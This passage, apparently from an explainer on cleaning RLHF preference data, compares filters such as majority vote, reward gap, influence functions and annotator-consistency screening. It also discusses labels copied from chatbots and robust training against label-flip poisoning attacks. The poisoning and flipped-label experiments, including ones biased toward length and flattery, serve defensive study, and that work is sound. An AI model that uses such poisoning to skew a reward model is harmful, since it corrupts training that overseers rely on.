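| GPT-4o judge, remove | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| GPT-4o judge, flip | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
| Reward gap, remove | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| Reward gap, flip | 5.25 | 4.11 | 6.13 | 5.21 |
| Majority vote, remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Majority vote, flip | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |

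Removing comparisons flagged by majority vote gave the best average score on every dataset. Removal beat flipping the labels in 11 of the 12 pairs in the table. When the researchers read 50 of the flagged HelpSteer2 comparisons, they found that many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a vague question. Flipping a label can't fix a bad prompt, and some of the flagged labels were correct, so flipping them would make them wrong.

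The winning filter also worked well with other training methods, raising the average score in 30 of 32 combinations of dataset and method with the same Llama model. Results were less consistent with other base models. All five models tested improved on Anthropic-HH and PKU-SafeRLHF, but only three improved on UltraFeedback and two on HelpSteer2, one of those by a negligible 0.004 points. HelpSteer2 had already gone through strict quality control, so it may have contained less for a filter to fix.

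An improvement in the trained model doesn't prove that the filter found false labels. One method keeps the most complex prompts and never looks at the labels. It did best on two datasets by another measure, the share of answers that GPT-4o judged at least as good as those of the model trained on uncleaned data. (This measure counts ties as successes, so a model scores above 50% against an equally good one if they sometimes tie.) Yeh and Li acknowledge that their benchmark can't measure recall or false positive rates, because nobody knows which of the original labels are wrong.

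### Labels copied from a similar model

A filter that relies on a model's judgment should be especially poor at finding labels copied from a similar model. Suppose 100 of 1,000 labels are copies, and a filter removes every label that its own model disagrees with. If agreement rates are roughly those in *TaP*, 80% between people and models and 90% between models, the filter removes 180 honest labels and 10 copies. Only about 5% of the removed labels are copies, compared with 10% if the filter removed labels at random, and the share of copies in the remaining data rises from 10% to 11.1%.

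Reward-gap filtering could fail in the same way even though it uses no outside model. Copied labels follow a consistent pattern that a reward model can learn easily. Honest labels that contradict the pattern would then have small or negative gaps.

The result depends on which chatbot the annotators copy from and which model the filter uses. The filter would catch more of these annotators if they copied from a weak chatbot that often disagreed with the filter's model. Agreement rates among current chatbots suggest this is less likely.

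Yeh and Li don't test this prediction, since none of their datasets is a known mixture of human labels and copies. UltraFeedback comes closest, but it has no human labels for the same comparisons. The filter in the RankPoison experiment was tested only on flipped labels. The argument therefore relies on agreement rates. A requester could test the prediction directly by adding known copies to verified human data and counting how many copies and how many human labels the filter removes.

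A requester could also treat an unusually high pass rate as a reason to look more closely at an annotator. At the rates above, about 160 of an honest annotator's 200 labels would pass, give or take six, compared with about 180 of a copier's. But careful people also agree with good models, so their pass rates may be high too. Conditioned correlated agreement deals with this more directly by measuring how much two annotators agree beyond what the model's label explains.

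### Tracing the influence of a label

Influence functions estimate how much a single label helps or harms a trained model. The standard of comparison is a validation set, a small collection of trusted comparisons that the requester picks. The influence of a training label d is

I(d) = −∇L(V)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × ∇ℓ(d)

Here ℓ(d) is the training loss on the label, and L(V) is the loss on the validation set. ∇ is the gradient, or how the loss changes with each of the model's parameters. H describes how sharply the total training loss curves around the trained model. A positive influence means giving the label more weight would make the model worse on the trusted comparisons.

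Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, tested whether influence scores could detect flipped labels in 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic-HH. They flipped 6.56% of the labels to favor longer responses in one experiment and 4.17% to favor flattery in another. Influence scores detected the flipped labels with an AUROC of 0.80 for length and 0.711 for flattery, compared with about 0.6 for other scoring methods. If the scores for flipped and unflipped labels follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.80 means catching about 32% of the flipped labels at a 5% false positive rate. With 6.56% of labels flipped, about 31% of the flags would be correct.

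Influence functions work much better when there is an undisputed right answer. *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli, 2026) used them to find nearly 90% of the wrong labels in a set of handwritten digits.

The validation set largely determines what the method can find. Fifty trusted comparisons were enough if they matched the training data, but a set drawn from HelpSteer2 lowered the AUROC to 0.620. To look for length bias, Min and colleagues used comparisons in which the better response was also short, which someone who didn't suspect length bias would have had no reason to do.

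The researchers also ran the method on the original labels and had people review the 100 it rated most harmful. The reviewers judged 47 wrong, 38 correct and 15 tied, compared with 13 wrong in a random sample of 100. This is useful evidence from real data, though a wrong label may come from carelessness as easily as from fabrication.

To find labels copied from chatbots, a requester could try a validation set of comparisons on which chatbots disagree with observed human annotators. Labels that train the model toward the chatbots' preferences should then look harmful, and the requester might identify who supplied them by adding up the influence of each annotator's labels. Min and colleagues didn't test this use, and the influence scores for single labels would probably be noisy.

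### Removing inconsistent annotators

Some filters remove annotators instead of individual labels. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, studied PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rated how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100. Removing the annotators who rated prompts most inconsistently changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of the prompts. The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the other half.

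Ghafouri and colleagues interpret much of the inconsistency as a sign that people had no settled preference. In PRISM, one annotator rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Of 44 cases in which someone gave clearly different scores to identical content, the researchers classified 25 as answers without an underlying opinion and 14 as opinions formed on the spot. They judged each case by its content and acknowledge that other researchers might classify borderline cases differently.

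The researchers argue that simple inattention doesn't explain the inconsistencies, because they persisted among annotators who passed attention checks. Averaging or a better statistical model might correct for careless mistakes, but averaging doesn't remove an error that pushes in one direction, and the less consistent annotators rated harm lower.

That last pattern has another possible cause. On a scale that stops at 100, an annotator who rates nearly everything on a subject as extremely harmful has less room to be inconsistent than one who is more lenient or who draws fine distinctions between similar prompts. Some of the removed annotators may therefore have held sincere minority views. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing or down-weighting them would improve a reward model.

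Consistency is also a poor test for fabrication. A language model can repeat its own judgments reliably, as the models in *Evaluative Fingerprints* did, so an annotator who copies every rating from one chatbot might look more consistent than an honest person. Filtering for consistency could then raise the share of machine-generated feedback.

### Choosing what to do with suspect data

Flipping a label makes sense only when the label is more likely to be wrong than right. Among the 100 labels that Min and colleagues had people review, flipping would have corrected 47 and made 38 correct ones wrong. Flipping makes even less sense for copied or paid labels, because many of them match what an honest annotator would have given.

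Removing flagged data is safer, but it discards any good data that was flagged by mistake. This does the most harm when the mistakes mostly affect one kind of person, such as annotators with unusual tastes or, on ranking sites, people who vote for underdogs.

Down-weighting suits a detector that gives probabilities. A requester who thinks an annotator is 40% likely to be copying could count each of that person's labels as 0.6 of a label, so a false alarm would do less damage. If several people appear to have copied the same chatbot's answer to one comparison, the requester could count them as one vote. But down-weighting doesn't neutralize a large campaign, because a thousand false ratings at a tenth of the normal weight still count as 100, which was enough to change the model's choices in the feedback-button experiment.

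Collecting the flagged judgments again adds new information, which the other responses don't. At Lambert's estimate of one to ten dollars per human preference, 100 new judgments cost between $100 and $1,000. The requester should use different annotators and observe them, because the original ones could consult the same chatbot again. Including some unflagged comparisons would also let the requester estimate how many bad labels the filter missed.

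Robust training keeps the suspect data and changes the learning method. In simulations with flipped labels, *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) found that ordinary DPO was among the methods that lost performance fastest, while robust versions declined more slowly. The paper's own method, which estimates how likely each label is to be flipped, performed best, and its estimates clearly separated flipped labels from the rest. But the researchers generated the flips themselves, and a real attacker may follow a different pattern.

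Most robust methods for existing datasets assume random noise, but *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) allows for a limited number of deliberate flips. In *Human Feedback Attack on Online RLHF*, Yang, Lyu and colleagues prove a similar guarantee for systems that collect feedback while they learn, as long as the designer knows a limit on how much the attacker can manipulate. Both approaches protect against reversed labels, but they offer no obvious protection against copied labels that carry a chatbot's habits, because those usually agree with honest labels. A requester who suspects copying still needs evidence about how the annotator worked.
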